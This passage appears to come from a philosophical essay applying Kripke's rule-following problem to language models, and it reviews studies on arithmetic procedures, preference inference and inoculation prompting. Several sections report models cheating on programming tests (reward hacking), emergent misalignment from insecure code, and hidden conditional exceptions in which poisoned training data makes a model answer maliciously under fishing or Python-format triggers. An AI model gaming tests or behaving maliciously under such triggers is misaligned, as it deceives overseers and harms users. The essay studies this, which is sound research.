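Barman and colleagues conclude that answering more questions correctly can't show that a model has learned a rule. They propose testing whether it can state a general rule and then apply it to new cases. In one of their examples, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to write her income as a formula, (a − b − c) × d. It then has to apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 53 and 89, and sells the rest for $17 each, which should give $3,485.

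They tested ten models on 214 such pairs. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the new problems. When they had to use their own formulas, they solved 86.9% and 72.0%. With quantities of up to 13 digits, these figures fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, fell from 59.3% to 2.3%.

The fall doesn't show that the models lost the rule. Qwen3-32B still wrote the right formula for 191 of the 214 problems but calculated only 90 of those 191 answers correctly. It did about equally well (45.3%) when Barman and colleagues gave it the same quantities and asked for the answer without a formula. So its errors probably came from the arithmetic. A person who knows how to multiply will also make mistakes with 13-digit numbers, especially without paper. Barman and colleagues had switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning, and the models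 could not run code.

Another experiment gives better evidence about whether a model is guided by a rule. The prompt contained a procedure for adding two numbers column by column, which required the model to record the remaining digits, the carry and the digits of the answer after every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right at five digits and 39 at 35 digits, but most of its records contained an error. Across all lengths, it removed the used digits correctly in over 99.9% of steps but recorded the right carry in only 49.4%, about what it would have got by always writing the same carry.

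For 55,900 + 40,560, the model wrote only zeros as the digits of the answer. Its final record would give a total of 100,000, but it then correctly answered 96,460. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the totals implied by its own records. According to the paper's main text, the model properly executed the supplied procedure for 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums, but an appendix seems to put the number at zero, even under lenient scoring. On either count, the procedure does not explain most of the correct answers, so the model must have conformed to the norm of addition by some other method.

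This evaluation also tests only a finite set of cases, so by its own argument it can't prove that a model follows a rule. It can still rule out particular explanations, such as "it got 96,460 by carrying out the steps it wrote down."

### Aims and ways of pursuing them

Kripke's problem has a formal counterpart in work on inferring what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function *R*, which says how much it values each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. The agent's policy, π, is then

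π = p(R).

We can observe only the policy. If a system always picks A over B, at least three pairs of aims and planner would produce that choice.

| What it values | How it chooses | What it picks |
|---|---|---|
| A at 1, B at 0 | takes the most valuable option | A |
| A at 0, B at 1 | takes the least valuable option | A |
| A and B at 0 | takes A whatever it values | A |

More observation won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if we already know what the agent would do in every situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. An assistant that always withholds private addresses may value privacy and protect it well. It may also want to expose people and be very bad at it, or it may have no relevant aims at all.

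It is natural to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity *K* of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They show that the fixed habit in the last row of the table does very well by this measure:

K(habit) ≤ K(π) + a little ≤ K(any pair that produces π) + a little more.

The first step holds because, once we have a program for the policy, we need only add "do this whatever you value". The second holds because applying the planner in any pair to its values gives a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Reversing both the values and the planner adds almost no complexity, since it takes only two minus signs. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether the system values A or is averse to it.

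The habit can be described without listing the move the system would make in every position. The description can contain a whole chess program, which is far shorter than such a list, together with the claim that the system would play these moves whatever it wanted. So the length of the list doesn't show that it is simpler to say the system wants to win.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would find reasonable is probably more complex than the habit. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of what these people want has to treat the effect as a bias and record its size for each product, while the habit just reproduces what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this part of the argument, but they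 prove the inequality for computer languages that can express the necessary steps briefly.

They conclude that we need "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what agents are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't get these from behaviour alone. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often the same ones.

We can examine a network's internal states as well as its policy. If researchers find a state that represents how good each option is, and changing that state changes the choice, the system isn't just acting from a fixed habit. Evidence that distinguishes valuing A from perversely avoiding B is harder to find. We could stipulate that a system values what it tends to bring about, which is a normative assumption but a fairly harmless one. Assuming that the assistant's disclosure to the courier was a mistake is riskier, because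 the assistant may be correctly following a norm that has an exception.

### Preferences that researchers planted

If researchers choose a system's preferences, they can check whether their methods recover those preferences. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a condo. Each kind of option had five attributes, and a random number between −100 and 100 set how much the character cared about each one.

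Suppose, using only two attributes, that Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −60. One condo scores 0.9 for height and 0.5 for area, and another scores 0.4 and 0.9. Then

first condo = 80 × 0.9 − 60 × 0.5 = 42
second condo = 80 × 0.4 − 60 × 0.9 = −22,

so he takes the first. He would also take it if he disliked high ceilings a little and large floors a lot, with weights of −20 and −90. A single choice therefore says little about his weights, but many choices between different condos say much more.

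The models trained on 50 choices by each character and never saw the weights that Plunkett and colleagues had picked. The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights the models were using. These estimates correlated with the picked weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models' reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

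This rules out two ways of giving a plausible answer without access to the preferences. The trained models can't have relied on common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the original models, which had not trained on the choices, gave reports that correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the new weights. They also can't have inferred the weights by looking back at their choices, because no choices appeared in the conversations where they gave their reports.

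A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since it means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, which raised the correlation to about 0.75 for the other half. The best result they know of for people is about 0.80. The training also improved reports about choices for new characters, whose preferences nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation for these reports, because the models' untrained preferences may come from the same common knowledge.

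Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may have taught the models to choose by certain weights and, separately, to describe those weights. Researchers could test this by changing an internal state that shifts a model's choices and checking whether its reports shift too.

The method for estimating the weights also assumes a planner, namely that the model adds up the weighted attributes and tends to pick the option with the higher total. If the model tended to pick the lower total, every estimated weight would have the wrong sign. Here the researchers could check the assumption because they had chosen the weights. Nobody can check it this way for a privacy norm that an assistant picked up from ordinary training.

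### Identical answers that teach different norms

Researchers can also train copies of a model on the same answers and vary only the prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, took short maths questions and rewrote the answers in capitalised Spanish. After training on these, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals even for unrelated questions. They then trained another copy with the line "You always speak in Spanish" added to every training prompt. When tested without that line, this copy almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. Adding a line about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

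Tan and colleagues suggest that the added line makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less to change. The usual measure of error in training is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the training answer. If a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, the error is about 4.6. If the prompt has told it to speak Spanish and the probability is 0.95, the error is about 0.05. Nothing in the prompt accounts for the capitals, so the model still has to learn those.

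The same method works on more worrying behaviour. Models trained on code with security flaws sometimes become malicious in general, a result known as emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, though the models still wrote insecure code. Telling the models in the prompt that their code often contains a subtle error also worked. A very similar line that didn't mention errors did not work, so the effect depends on the line's content, not just its presence.

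Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on cheating. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions to programming problems that passed only the test shown in the prompt. For example, if the problem is to double a number and the test checks that 3 gives 6, a cheating solution returns 6 for every input. These solutions fit the norm "pass the visible test", but they also fit "do what the user asks" if the user has asked for a solution that passes only that test. Models trained with such a request in the prompt later cheated less and solved more problems than those trained without it. With two of the four wordings of the request, they also solved more problems than the original model, although every solution in training was a cheat.

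Small changes in an instruction's wording can greatly change its effect. In another of Wichers and colleagues' experiments, the user's solution to a maths problem was always correct in the training data, and the training answers always agreed with it. An instruction to "behave as if" the solution was correct made the model less likely to agree with wrong solutions later, but "respond as if" was much less effective.

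The models in these experiments learned from demonstrations. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect with reinforcement learning. A model that earned reward by cheating on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, but much less so if its training prompts had said that cheating was acceptable. So "It does what earned reward in training" is an incomplete explanation, even when we know exactly which outputs earned reward. We also need to know what the model had reason, given its prompts, to treat as the point of the task.

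### Norms with hidden exceptions

A model that passes the usual tests after such training may still have a norm with an exception. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no malicious answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip or how to make a quick buck. But 8.7% of its answers were malicious when they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, and 4.3% were malicious when they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

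This model's norm was to be harmless except near the sea, which has much the same shape as Kripke's quus, though quus seems contrived. Testing the model on a thousand more questions about road trips would not have revealed the exception, just as checking more sums of numbers below 57 would not distinguish quus from plus.

The exception can depend on a detail as small as the answer's format. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, the model gave malicious answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When asked to write its answer as a piece of Python text, it gave malicious answers 25.0% of the time, and with only 20% insecure code the rate was still 22.3%. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations did not reliably remove the malicious answers.

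Inoculation prompts leave exceptions too. Dubiński and colleagues found that instructions resembling the inoculation prompt could bring misbehaviour back even if they had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but didn't disappear, when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning. If a model has learned to cheat only when told to, forbidding cheating should make it cheat less, so the finding counts against "It does what the user asks" as a full account of what these models learned. They seem to have learned in part to react to a kind of sentence, much as the assistant in the flowers case might react to the words "home address".

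Such exceptions are hard to find without knowing what was in the training data. A tester who doesn't know about the poisonous fish has no more reason to ask about fishing trips than about anything else.

### Norms in conflict

To learn which of two norms is authoritative, we have to find a request for which they require different responses. In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues tested the principles in developers' published specifications this way. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as helping a business to make money and treating its customers fairly, and sent them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' answers differed significantly on over 70,000 of these requests. OpenAI's models also broke OpenAI's specification much more often on requests where their answers differed from one another.

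If a model reliably chooses fairness over profit in such cases, we can rule out that it ranks profit above fairness, at least at those stakes. The disagreements between models also show that we can't infer a model's priorities from its developer's document. When two principles conflict and the document doesn't rank them, models can resolve the conflict differently and each still conform to some reading of the text. But the test doesn't show why a model ranks its values as it does. Its results may also not generalize, since a model that favours fairness in a request about prices may not favour it in one about salaries.

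In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) try to trace a model's reasons in such conflicts back to its training data. They began with a collection of everyday moral rules about fairness and cheating, drawn from online communities. For each of 2,894 situations, they had a separate model write an opposite rule that favoured self-interest. They then took three models with 9 to 12 billion parameters and trained two versions of each, one on the original rules and one on the opposites.

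All the models faced 100 dilemmas. In half of them, an assistant discovers that its user is keeping a secret, such as an addiction, from a partner, and must conceal it or reveal it. In the other half, an assistant in a personnel department finds that favouritism decided an appointment, and must process the decision quietly or leak the evidence to the candidate who lost out. Models trained on the opposite rules tended to justify their choices by self-interest, such as the need to avoid bad consequences. They also reused respectable phrases such as "setting boundaries" to justify keeping a secret.

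Both versions of a model trained on the same situations, so the difference can't come from the subject matter alone. It may not come only from the rules either, because the self-interested training texts were 2.3 times as long as the originals and used a vocabulary 3.9 times as large. The models may have learned a style of elaborate excuse along with a norm. Training them on self-interested texts of the same length as the originals would help separate the effect of the style from that of the norm.

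Nguyen and colleagues treat a model's stated reason as its public account of what it did, and they acknowledge the debate about whether such accounts are faithful. That debate matters here because a norm of privacy would require the assistant to conceal the user's secret, but a self-interested assistant might also conceal it to avoid trouble, so only the stated reason suggests which norm produced the choice. A better test would be a dilemma in which the assistant gains by revealing the secret. If it still conceals it, self-interest becomes a much less plausible explanation.

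Instructions could easily override the norm that either kind of training produced. Nguyen and colleagues found that a line in the system prompt could suppress the self-interested pattern in models trained on it and bring it out in models that were not.
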